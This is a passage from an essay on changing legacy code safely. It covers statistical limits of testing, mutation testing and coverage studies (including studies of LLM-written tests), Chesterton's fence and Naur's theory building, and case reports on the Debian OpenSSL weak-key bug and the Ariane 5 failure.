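Daniels and Tudor say that the count n must restart after any change to the code, unless someone can justify keeping the old evidence. GitHub compared tens of millions of merges while replacing its merge code, but under this rule only the comparisons made after the last fix count toward n. Even restarting from zero may be too generous. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the earlier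 failure in the record and assume that the fix achieved nothing.

Reusing the same inputs after each edit weakens the evidence further. If a programmer makes 20 attempts at a rewrite, and each differs from the original on a different 0.15% of inputs, any one attempt has only about a 5% chance of passing 2,000 random tests, but the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A programmer who keeps trying until the tests pass should therefore make the final comparison on fresh inputs and against the original program. If a refactoring takes 100 steps and the programmer compares each version only with the one before, differences of up to 0.15% per step could add up to 15%.

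### Very low failure rates

Some software needs a failure probability far below any of these numbers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a 10-hour flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion flights without a failure. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers running a single copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for even one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

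They also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The exception is a system that rarely receives input but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. This exception doesn't cover flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs every second.

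Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Under their assumptions, someone with no prior opinion about a program who has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure should put the probability of another t hours without a failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. Claiming much more than this requires strong reasons for confidence from outside the test.

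If a team has used a method successfully n times and has no other evidence about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes. They also discuss building trust through a series of small improvements, which resembles refactoring in small steps. They find this convincing only when each version runs long enough to build up a record and the interactions among the parts are simple and well understood. They report that in some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it.

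Most programs that people refactor don't need levels close to these, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 may be plenty for a shop's receipts. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Computers had become much faster since 1993, which made very long tests practical, but the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. When two versions are compared, the doubt is whether the tool checks everything that matters.

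### Varying the inputs and varying the code

A test suite runs the same code on different inputs, and all these calculations are about adding more inputs. Understanding-why, which Ben had of the weather-station program, also includes knowing how the program's behavior would change if its code were different. Even a complete list of a program's inputs and outputs would not contain that information, because many different programs could produce the same list.

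For example, the line `n+=4` in `formatText` moves the position forward after a slash. The table shows what the function returns with the 4 and with three other numbers in its place.

| Places moved after a slash | `<b>hi</b>` | `<b>hi</b> you` | `<em>hi</em> you` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `hi>` | `hi> you` | `him> you` |
| 3 | `hi` | `hi you` | `hi> you` |
| 4 (the actual code) | `hi` | `hiyou` | `hi you` |
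| 5 | `hi` | `hiou` | `hiyou` |

Characterization tests record entries from the row for 4. Someone who had seen only that row could not say what a 3 would do. The other rows show that the function must move forward by the length of the tag's name plus 2 to remove a closing tag cleanly. That is 3 places for `b` and 4 for `em`, and it should be 6 for `code`, which is not in the table. Someone who knows this rule can predict the effect of edits that nobody has tried.

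A programmer can fill in such a table by changing the number, running the function, and changing it back. Each run shows how one change affects the output for one input. Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, does this systematically. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a `+` that becomes a `-`. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails, and it survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

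The mutant with `n+=3` survives the first three tests of `formatText`, whose inputs are `plain text`, `<>` and `<b>hi</b>`. A test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed line, the change alters the program's internal state, and that alteration reaches an output the test checks. The first two inputs contain no slash, so the changed line never runs. It does run on the third input, but a jump of 3 also goes past the end of the text, so the output is the same. The fourth test, which expects `hiyou` from `<b>hi</b> you`, fails because the mutant returns `hi you`.

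This shows that the 4 determines what happens to the space after a bold word, but not why anyone chose 4. Perhaps the programmer counted the four characters in `</b>` and forgot that the function starts counting from the slash. Or perhaps the pages contained only `<em>` tags at the time, and 4 was right. More mutants would not help to decide between these explanations, because the code behaves the same way whichever is true. The failing test also doesn't show which version is better, and for bold text most people would prefer the mutant.

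Mutation testing also leaves much of the work of understanding to the programmer, who still has to find the pattern in the list of surviving mutants. The tool usually makes one change at a time, while real edits often combine several, and a program with 100 possible changes has 4,950 pairs of them. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. For example, when `formatText` looks for the end of a tag, it keeps going while its position is less than the length of the text. Replacing "less than" with "not equal to" doesn't affect the program's behavior, because the position goes up by one each time and cannot skip past the end. Recognizing this takes the kind of reasoning about code that the tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

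### Tests as attempts to break the code

In his 2025 article on characterization tests, Mark Seemann, who writes ploeh blog, treats the claim that a program works as a hypothesis and each test as an experiment that could refute it. Every pass corroborates the hypothesis a little more. He would say that proof is the wrong standard, because scientists cannot prove a theory either, but come to accept one after it survives serious attempts to refute it. He gives no number at which the evidence becomes sufficient, and says science has none either. At some point, the people responsible decide they are confident enough to release the program.

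This is a good account of how tests build confidence, but it matters how hard the attempts at refutation were. The first three tests of `formatText` add no evidence about the space after a bold word, however often they pass, because none of them could fail if that space changed. A characterization test becomes an attempt at refutation only when the code changes.

Seemann deliberately breaks his own code to show that a test can fail, which answers part of this objection. In his restaurant example, changing a reservation should save it and send a confirmation. The program should also send a message to the customer's old email address, but only if the address has changed. Seemann deleted the condition about the address, and the test failed on the line that checks for the unwanted message. He thus varied the code as well as the inputs, and confirmed what that condition does. But he had written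 the code, so he knew which line to break and which assertion should then fail. Someone who inherited the program could make random edits and learn from the failures, but it would take much longer, and they would have to find the pattern themselves.

Tests accumulate knowledge in Seemann's sense, mostly about what the code does. They also help people understand why it behaves that way when people break the code deliberately and think about the results. They don't reveal why the code was designed that way, because experiments on the code can only show how it behaves.

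### Coverage and mutation scores

Teams rarely judge their tests this carefully. They usually look at coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision. Low coverage is a clear warning, since tests can't detect a change in a line they never run. High coverage is much less informative. For example, the first three tests of `formatText` run every line and branch but miss both the `n+=3` mutant and the one-line rewrite.

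*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared the coverage of test suites with how well they caught mutants. Suites with higher coverage caught more, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was low to moderate. According to a 2021 summary on It Will Never Work in Theory, a blog about software research, most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests.

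Mutation scores have a similar weakness. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues found in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018) that suite size accounted for much of the apparent link between killing mutants and catching real faults. Leith adds in *Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) that the score has no validated absolute scale. The tests for a tool written by Claude killed 58.8% of mutants, and those for part of Django, a widely used web framework, killed 58.3%. These scores suggest that the two suites are about equally strong, but not that either would miss four in ten real mistakes. Mutation scores are more reliable for ranking suites of similar size than for estimating the share of real faults a suite would catch.

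The results are somewhat different for tests that language models write. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) collected 101,123 tests that 11 models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Mutation scores correlated equally well with bugs caught. But both measures only weakly predicted which of a single model's suites were better, so they are more useful for choosing a model than for judging the tests it writes. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) also found a weak correlation, 0.11, between line coverage and mutation score, largely because nearly all the suites had coverage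 close to 100%.

A team about to change old code will probably find the list of surviving mutants more useful than the mutation score. If a mutant survives on a line the team plans to edit, the tests would also miss a similar mistake by a programmer, so the team can add a test before starting.

Neither measure can show whether the behavior the tests protect is correct. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the buggy code instead, coverage no longer indicated which tests would expose the bug. One Java method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal whenever they contained the same characters, but the buggy version treated them as different if the program stored them in different ways. A model given the correct version wrote a test asserting that "abc" equals "abc", but the same model, given the buggy version, wrote one asserting that they differ.

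## Arguments for finding the reason first: Chesterton's fence and programming as theory building

No number of characterization tests would show Ana that the weather-station program drops zeros because of a faulty sensor. Some writers think she should find out the reason before she changes the line. The best-known argument for this is Chesterton's fence, which is older than electronic computers.

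### Chesterton's parable

Chesterton tells the story in "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of *The Thing* (1929) that defends the family against people who want to abolish it. A fence stands across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A more intelligent reformer replies, "I certainly won't let you clear it away," and sends him off to think. Once the first reformer can come back and say what the fence is for, the second "may allow" him to destroy it.

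The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. Fences don't grow by themselves. Somebody built this one, almost certainly for a reason.
2. Nobody can judge whether the reason was good without knowing what it was.
3. If something that people like us made looks completely pointless, we have very probably missed something.
4. So anyone who wants to remove the fence must first find out what it is for.

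In Chesterton's parable, the person who wants to remove the fence bears the whole burden of proof. The intelligent reformer who refuses permission never explains what the fence is for, and may not know. If someone can't see a use for the fence, that counts as evidence about their own understanding.

Chesterton would still let someone remove a fence if they knew its history and concluded that its purpose was bad, had become bad or no longer applied. He imagines a duchess who wants to play leapfrog, and advises her to work out what principle or prejudice she would be violating and then go ahead.

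Chesterton conflates two kinds of knowledge. The reformer in his story has to see the fence's present use, but his commentary asks about the past: how the fence arose and what purposes it was supposed to serve. The difference matters in software because people may use a program in ways its programmers never planned.

### Fences in code

MacIver (2013), in *Chesterton's patch*, says the parable describes what nearly always happens when programmers meet unfamiliar code. Old code collects special cases, each added to handle some situation, and newcomers want to replace the ugly result with something clean. MacIver suggests first asking what each special case was meant to prevent. Dudycz (2022), in *What do the British writer and his fence have to do with Software Architecture?*, reports that he and his colleagues more than once removed a condition that looked meaningless, and then an angry client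 called because a critical feature had stopped working.

Dudycz's remedy combines the search for reasons with testing. He writes down how he thinks the process works, shows the description to people around the business, and corrects it. Then he writes tests based on it without changing the code. A failing test may mean that he set it up badly or misunderstood the code, but often it shows that the program doesn't match what the business does. He records what he learns in the project's files, and only then decides whether to remove the fence or strengthen it. Because his tests start from what people think the code should do, they can reveal a disagreement where Feathers's characterization tests would simply record the code's behavior.

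To find the reason for a puzzling line, Ediger (2022), in *How to Find the Value in Legacy Code*, recommends checking the version history, which shows what else changed at the same time, along with issue trackers and help-desk records, and asking anyone who uses the system. He also treats a system's long survival as evidence that it does its job. That is reasonable for the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence that any one line is needed, since a useless line that does no harm survives as easily as a useful one.

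Popular versions of the rule tend to omit Chesterton's permission to remove things. Ediger's paraphrase says only to find out who put up the fence, and why, before advocating its removal. Wikipedia's essay on Chesterton's fence, written for the encyclopedia's editors, opens with a one-line summary that tells them not to change something until they understand why it is the way it is. Both only imply the permission. Swizec, in *Chesterton's true lesson*, complains that most engineers remember only the warning against deleting bad code, when the deeper lesson is to delete it once they understand it and find that its purpose has gone. Other retellings strengthen his premises. The website Farnam Street says that every law, however weird, arose to address some problem or serve some constituency, whereas Chesterton claimed only that this was extremely probable.

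### Naur's theory of a program

Chesterton's rule concerns one fence at a time, while the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur writes about understanding a whole program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main thing programmers produce is their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documents are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

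Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each piece of the code deals with in the world and why it is written the way it is. Ben and Carla could do much of that between them. But Naur's programmers can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Suppose the weather station buys a sensor that sends −99 when it fails. A programmer with the theory would recognize the old problem of the zeros and put the new check beside the old one. Without the theory, a programmer might let the bad readings into the total and subtract them at the end. The output could be identical, but the next programmer would inherit two mechanisms that do the same job.

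Naur thinks nobody could write this knowledge down completely, because people see such resemblances the way they recognize a face or a tune, without following rules. A student who has learned that force equals mass times acceleration still has to see how it applies to pendulums and planets.

His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same programming language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design, even though the documents discussed at length the facilities it should have used.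 Group A spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, and group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers then took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but many miscellaneous additions had made it ineffective.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who found its faults had worked on it since the design stage and relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code. They couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at particular installations had full documentation and guidance, but regularly got into difficulties that the fault-finders cleared up easily.

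These are anecdotes without a comparison group. Nobody knows how the compiler would have looked after ten more years with group A, or with successors who had a strong set of tests. But characterization tests could not have prevented the damage Naur describes. He points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly, but that only some of them fit the program's theory, so group B's rejected proposals might have passed every test.

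### Can a dead program come back to life?

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep producing useful results for years, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documents alone. He concedes that programmers probably rarely have only documents to work from, because new programmers usually know something of what the original team knew. Even so, he thinks they should usually discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more than reviving the program and perhaps less.

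This advice conflicts with Chesterton's rule, because a team that throws away the code also throws away the parts whose purpose it never learned.

David Parnas's *Software Aging* (1994) describes the same problem as Naur but proposes a different remedy. Parnas, a software engineering researcher, calls changes by people who don't understand the original design "ignorant surgery". A designer usually starts with a simple concept, and anyone who understands it can find the places that a change should affect. Changes made without that understanding almost always damage the program's structure, and later programmers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, neither the designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. Parnas adds that observers in the industry's early years had documented systems in which each correction introduced,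 on average, more than one new error.

For old programs he recommends writing the missing documentation, which means examining the code systematically. He once asked an undergraduate to document software that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student wasn't looking for bugs, but to write the documentation he had to study every routine carefully. He suggested some changes, and after they were made the software worked again.

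One student's success with one piece of software is limited evidence, but it counts against a literal reading of "strictly impossible". Naur could answer that the student built a new theory, which may differ from the author's. That is probably true, but a maintainer needs only a theory good enough to guide the next change. Parnas warns that documents written after a product ships are usually not very accurate, and a large system would be much harder to recover than software a student can read routine by routine.

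*Holding A Theory*, a reply to Naur, takes a position between the two. It argues that code conveys part of its theory through traces that refer to one another, and that language models are extremely good at following these traces even though they lack the theory. This would explain why the models tend to extend programs in aberrant ways, much as group B did.

### When there is no reason to find

Chesterton thought it very unlikely that escaped lunatics or sleepwalkers had built the fence. But programmers often leave things behind without meaning to, such as a copied line that has no function in its new place, or a delay that somebody added while hunting a bug and forgot to remove. The developers LaToza and Myers surveyed wanted to know whether code was intentional or accidental, so they evidently thought both were possible. It is also unclear how far AI-written code has design reasons. A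 search can sometimes establish that a line was an accident, which should satisfy the rule. If the search finds nothing, the rule gives no point at which to stop.

Sometimes there was a reason, but nobody can find out what it was. *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected* gives the example of a road painted pink for a reason known only to someone who has since died, and questions whether everyone else must keep it pink forever. The essay proposes keeping an unexplained fence if it costs nothing to maintain. If it costs a million a year, the essay proposes asking whether an unknown and possibly bad reason is worth that much.

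The rule also favors whatever already exists, because it requires a reason to remove code but none to keep it. Keeping code can be harmful. Kode Vicious, in *Removing Kode*, an advice column for programmers, warns that features few people use still give attackers another way into a system. People also can't always trust the reasons they are given. According to Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters*, owners typically replied that they needed their servers, but some were hoarding them.

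The online post *The problem with Chesterton's fence* applies the rule to the practice of taking down fences. If that practice is established and has a decent record, the rule protects it too. This argument mostly shows that we can't use the rule to decide how much weight to give the mere fact that something exists.

### Removing something to see who complains

Programmers and system administrators can often test whether something is needed by removing it, keeping a way to put it back, and waiting, which Chesterton's reformer couldn't do. Microsoft's *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management* describes how the company did this before moving its computing to the cloud. Microsoft didn't always know who owned a server, so engineers turned off relatively inactive ones and waited for someone to complain. They expected to find a few unused machines, but about 15% of all machines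 were unused.

*Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022) explains that before turning any servers off, Microsoft picked out machines that used 0–2% of their processing capacity around the clock, then checked a database for a recorded owner. In some cases Microsoft found the owner and worked with them to retire the machine.

Silence after a shutdown is hard to interpret, because the wait may have been too short. *Audit By Shutting Stuff Down* (2007) reports that someone may need a service back within an hour of its removal, or only after a month. Red Hat's *What is your Linux server hardware decommissioning process?* describes two companies that disconnected servers from the network for two weeks as part of a 30-day process. Its author sometimes had to reverse the process. Microsoft found machines that people used for only a few days a month or at busy times of the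 year, which a two-week disconnection could easily miss. Other guidance from Red Hat recommends asking about rare but vital uses that logs may not show, and testing backups before relying on them.

Deleted code is usually easier to restore than a removed server. Kode Vicious points out that a version-control system, which stores every earlier version of a program, can return deleted code at any time. But restoring the code doesn't undo what the program did in the meantime. If Ana deletes the line that drops zeros and restores it a month later, the station will still have published a month of different averages.

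### Search or trial: a small calculation

The choice between searching for a reason and trying a removal depends heavily on how soon somebody would notice a mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something still relies on a piece of code. A full investigation takes 16 hours and always gives the right answer. Deleting the code does no harm if nothing relies on it. Otherwise it does damage worth 4 hours of work a day until somebody notices, and restoring the code then takes 1 hour. If noticing takes D days, the expected cost of a trial removal is:

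0.2 × (4D + 1) hours

A programmer could also spend one hour reading the version history and asking colleagues, and try the removal only if that doesn't settle the question. If the hour settles half of the cases where something relies on the code and half of those where nothing does, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (4D + 1) hours.

| Days until somebody notices | Trial removal at once | Full investigation | One-hour search, then a trial if necessary |
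|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 hours | 16 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 20 | 16.2 hours | 16 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 90 | 72.2 hours | 16 hours | 37.1 hours |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. When mistakes appear within a day, even a one-hour search is barely worth doing. When they take months to appear, the full investigation is clearly best. In between, a short search followed by a trial is best, which is close to what Microsoft did.

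The table understates the time a full investigation takes because it leaves out failed searches. Suppose the investigation fails half the time, and the programmer then follows Chesterton and keeps the code. In four out of five of those cases, nothing relies on it. If keeping useless code takes 40 hours of work over the years, the failed searches add 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16 hours on average, which doubles the total time for investigating.

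The case for investigating first is much stronger when the damage would be irreversible. If a wrong deletion would mean losing 10,000 hours for good, a reliable 16-hour investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of such damage is above 1 in 625. Chesterton was writing about institutions such as the family, which nobody can restore from a backup, so his rule suits them better than it suits most code.

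The formula also assumes that somebody eventually notices the problem. When a Debian maintainer disabled code that helped make encryption keys unpredictable, the programs kept producing keys that looked normal.

### Hyrum's law

Someone who finds the reason for a piece of code may still not know what changing it would break. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who worked on widely used libraries, saw the simplest changes cause failures in distant systems. He concluded, in what is now called Hyrum's law, that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, even those the documentation doesn't guarantee.

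*Hyrum's Law* (2022) gives an example from the book *Software Engineering at Google*. Programs often store items in a hash-based set, which doesn't guarantee any particular order. If a program still returns the items in the same order every time, its users may come to rely on that order. Nobody chose the order, so someone who looks for its purpose will correctly find none. They could then change it, believing the change is safe, and break other people's programs.

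The same thing can happen when the reason is known. Carla's reason for dropping zeros no longer applied once the weather station replaced its sensor. But suppose the local council treats icy roads whenever the station reports an average below −2, a threshold it chose from the distorted figures. On a day with readings of −3, 0 and 0, the program reports −3 before calibration. Without the line it would report −1, and the council would leave the roads untreated. Deleting the line is still a repair, but somebody has to warn the council, and Carla may never have heard of its rule.

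Hyrum's law is an observation from experience with very widely used software. It is less of a concern for a function with only three callers, because a programmer can read all three. When code has many unknown users, knowing why it was written is a poor substitute for finding out who uses it now. Chesterton's demand to see the use of the fence would include finding this out if "use" meant present use, but learning the fence's history would not be enough.

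### Which changes need the reason

For some changes, a programmer can rely on knowing what the code does now, without knowing why it was designed that way. Kode Vicious would immediately delete code that no path through the program can reach, and a good compiler can often identify such code. A programmer who moves part of `formatText` into its own method doesn't need to know why anyone chose to skip four places, as long as the new version still skips four. However, a programmer who also has Naur's kind of theory is more likely to choose a structure that makes later changes easier.

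Knowing what code does now is also enough to justify removing it if somebody would quickly notice the removal and could easily reverse it. Kode Vicious advises waiting until a major release, when users expect changes, to remove features that a few people still use.

To change behavior deliberately, a programmer has to know what the behavior should be. Deciding whether `formatText` should return `hiyou` or `hi you` requires knowing what the output is used for now. The original purpose is useful evidence, but it may be out of date, and the people who use the output may know more about its current use than the person who wrote the code.

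Knowing the reason for a design matters most when a mistake would stay hidden until it had done serious damage. A security check may appear to do nothing for years, and neither a test suite nor a two-week trial is likely to include the attack it was meant to stop. A programmer who knows why the check is there can at least test for that attack.

Knowing the reason for code also matters when the code stays the same but its circumstances change. For example, engineers reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket on Ariane 5, which flew a different path. The weather station's new sensor is a smaller example, because anyone who knew Carla's reason could have predicted the trouble with the winter averages.

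## Case reports: Debian OpenSSL, Ariane 5 and Knight Capital

Three failures are unusually well documented, including what people knew when they changed old code or decided to keep it. In 2006, a programmer working on the Debian operating system removed a line that turned out to be essential. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded because its engineers had kept a function the rocket didn't need. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when a function it had stopped using nine years earlier began running again.

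### Debian: the same line in two places

Debian is a widely used version of Linux. It includes OpenSSL, a library that other programs use for encryption. OpenSSL makes secret keys from random numbers, which it gets by collecting unpredictable data in a pool and scrambling it. The scrambling follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows what went into the pool can work out the key.

In April 2006, a Debian user found that Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors, was producing warnings about OpenSSL. The library was reading memory that nobody had put anything into yet, which usually means that a programmer has made a mistake. OpenSSL's programmers had done it deliberately, because leftover data could do the pool no harm and might make it less predictable. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's copy of OpenSSL, traced the warnings to two lines, which Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability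 has widespread effects*, sets side by side. They contain the same instruction:

```c
// in the function that adds data to the pool
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

// in the function that supplies random numbers
#ifndef PURIFY
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
#endif
```

The second line mixes in whatever is already in the memory where the random numbers will go. This adds little, and OpenSSL already had a build option, PURIFY, that left the line out. The first line mixes in the data the caller supplies, which sometimes includes leftover memory but also includes the unpredictable data that makes the keys secret.

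Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, thinks Roeckx was misled because one of the lines was clearly optional and the other looked just like it. The user who reported the warnings had proposed a correct fix. Roeckx replied that the warnings came from several places, so the fault must be in the function they had in common. Cox calls this inference wrong but reasonable.

Roeckx then roughly followed Chesterton's rule by trying to find out what the lines were for. On May 1, 2006, he asked OpenSSL's development mailing list about removing both, and admitted that he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the random numbers, except that the pool might receive less randomness. Of the two people who gave substantive replies, one, writing from an OpenSSL address, favored removing the lines if it helped with debugging, and the other reported that the PURIFY option had stopped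 the warnings for him. Roeckx removed both lines.

People have argued ever since about who was at fault. Cox reads both replies as permission, though he agreed with a commenter that the first might have meant only a temporary change for debugging. The OpenSSL developer Ben Laurie said Roeckx had asked in the wrong place. But Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, reports that OpenSSL's website described the list as the place to discuss the library's development, and that neither the site nor the documentation gave the address Laurie preferred. Roeckx had quoted the two lines without naming the functions around them, and he didn't send the OpenSSL team his finished change to review. A review might still have missed the mistake. Hudson (2008), who used the affected systems, wrote in *The actual change* that he had missed the difference between the two lines when he first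 read the change, after Debian had announced the problem.

Laurie (2008), in *The perils of security tools*, called the case a stunning example of what happens when people blindly fix whatever a tool reports. Others drew the rule that nobody should fix a bug they don't understand. *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* (2008) rightly objects that programmers sometimes think they understand code when they don't. Roeckx knew that he didn't understand these lines and asked about them, but the mistaken answer came from someone who had reason to think he understood them.

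### 32,767 keys

Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) explain in *When Private Keys are Public* that the altered function still mixed in the length of each piece of data, but none of its contents. The only input that varied much between computers was the process number, which Linux assigns to each running program. OpenSSL mixed this in so that a program and its copies would produce different random numbers.

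Process numbers ran from 1 to 32,767, so each type of computer could produce only 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size. (SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer.) The Debian wiki counts three relevant types of computer, which gives 98,301 streams of random numbers. According to Yilek and colleagues, an attacker could generate all the possible keys in hours or days, then look up the secret half of any weak key they found.

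*New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) announced the repair on May 13, 2008, almost 20 months after the first vulnerable version appeared. Installing it didn't replace the keys people had already made. A few days after the announcement, Yilek and colleagues began scanning more than 50,000 secure web servers. They found weak keys on 751 of them, and 30% of those 751 still had weak keys almost six months later. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 survey that found 31,111 SSH hosts with weak keys.

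### Why the weak keys looked normal

Weak keys looked like strong ones because the generator still scrambled its tiny input into output with no visible pattern. Cox couldn't think of a randomness test on a single process that it would have failed. OpenSSL's safeguard didn't help either. The library does not supply random numbers if the pool is estimated to be too predictable, but the estimate is based on figures supplied by callers for the data they add. After the change, the estimate still included data that the generator no longer used.

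To see the fault, somebody had to compare keys from different processes. If the process numbers are independent and all N = 32,767 are equally likely, the probability that n keys are all different is approximately

e^(−n(n − 1)/(2N))

This falls to one half when n is about 1.18 × √N, or 213.

| Keys compared | Chance of at least one duplicate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 213 | 50% |
| 500 | 98% |

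A tester who knew this might generate 10,000 keys and expect about 1,400 repeats. But the obvious method is to run the key generator 10,000 times in a row on one computer. Linux assigns process numbers in order, so each run gets a new number and produces a new key, and no duplicate appears until the numbers reach 32,767 and wrap around. Generating all the keys within one process would not reveal the problem either, because the pool changes each time the program takes numbers from it.

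In real use, duplicates could be much more common than the formula predicts. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a first-person account by a man who ran virtual machines for a marketing company in Nevada. In 2007, he noticed that more than half of the machines with the new Debian release had the same SSH key, so two picked at random had at least about a one-in-four chance of matching. He had set up each machine with the same script, and the same number of programs had run by the time it made the key. When he tried to reproduce the problem, he checked the machine first or edited the script, which changed the process number and gave him a different key. He gave up, replaced the duplicate keys and told nobody.

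GitHub ran into the same fault in May 2008, when some users found that they could open other users' projects. In *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability*, Palmer (2024) recalls that he was the first suspect, because he had recently changed how GitHub looked up SSH keys. He and GitHub's staff found two users with the same key, then another pair who shared a different one. They noticed that everyone involved used Debian or its relative Ubuntu, but Debian announced the fault before they had traced it. Luciano Bello, who traced it, had discovered it by accident. According to comments under Cox's article, he needed many prime numbers and kept getting the same ones.

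### A characterization test for random numbers

The generator's ordinary output should be different every time, so a characterization test can't record it. But the scrambling follows fixed rules, so a programmer could use seams to supply a fixed seed (the data that goes into the pool), a fixed process number and memory with known contents, and save the output as a golden master. Deleting the first line would change the output, and the test would fail.

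Deleting the second line would also make the test fail. Roeckx intended to change what went into the pool, so he would have expected both failures and could easily have approved the new output.

A better test would run the generator with two different seeds of the same length, with everything else equal, and require the outputs to differ. This test fails if the first line is removed but passes if only the second is. Recording what the program does would not produce this test, because whoever writes it has to know that the seed should affect the output. Roeckx's message shows that he knew this, and he didn't need to understand the whole generator to write the test.

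Removing the second line had an effect too. Debian's repair restored the first line but left the second one out. In 2013, somebody demonstrated a program that kept starting copies of itself until Linux reused a process number, and two copies with the same number then got the same random bytes. With the second line restored, they got different ones. Roeckx (2013), in *Valgrind patch leftovers*, replied that nothing was wrong with Debian's version. He argued that programs should add fresh data to the pool after copying themselves, and that a program that cleared its memory first would probably have had the same problem with the original code. He was probably right that nobody should rely on leftover memory, but by Hyrum's law somebody may have been doing so.

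### Ariane 5: a function the rocket didn't need

The first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after takeoff on June 4, 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presents the findings of the Inquiry Board, which Lions chaired.

Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one of them a backup. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. It included an alignment function, which works out which directions are down and north while the rocket stands on the launch pad. The results are meaningless once the rocket is moving, but on both rockets the function kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

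This had made sense on the earlier Arianes, where a countdown might stop in the last few seconds, after the units had switched to flight mode. If the function was still running, engineers could restart the countdown without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch in a different order and did not need it. The Board reports that the engineers kept the function so that the two rockets would share software, "presumably" because they thought it "not wise to make changes in software which worked well on Ariane 4".

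One of the function's variables rose with the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be greater than 32,767. On Ariane 4, the variable never came near this limit early in the flight. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the conversion failed about 30 seconds after lift-off.

The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind, so the backup stopped, and the active unit stopped less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

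The engineers had looked for this type of error, identified seven variables that might cause it, and protected four. They left out the other three partly to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity, and partly because they had reasoned that these variables either could not get too large or had a wide margin of safety. The Board found that they had "not analysed or fully understood" what values the variable that caused the error might take after lift-off. They did not record their reasoning in the source code, and outside reviewers would have had trouble finding it among the project's other documents.

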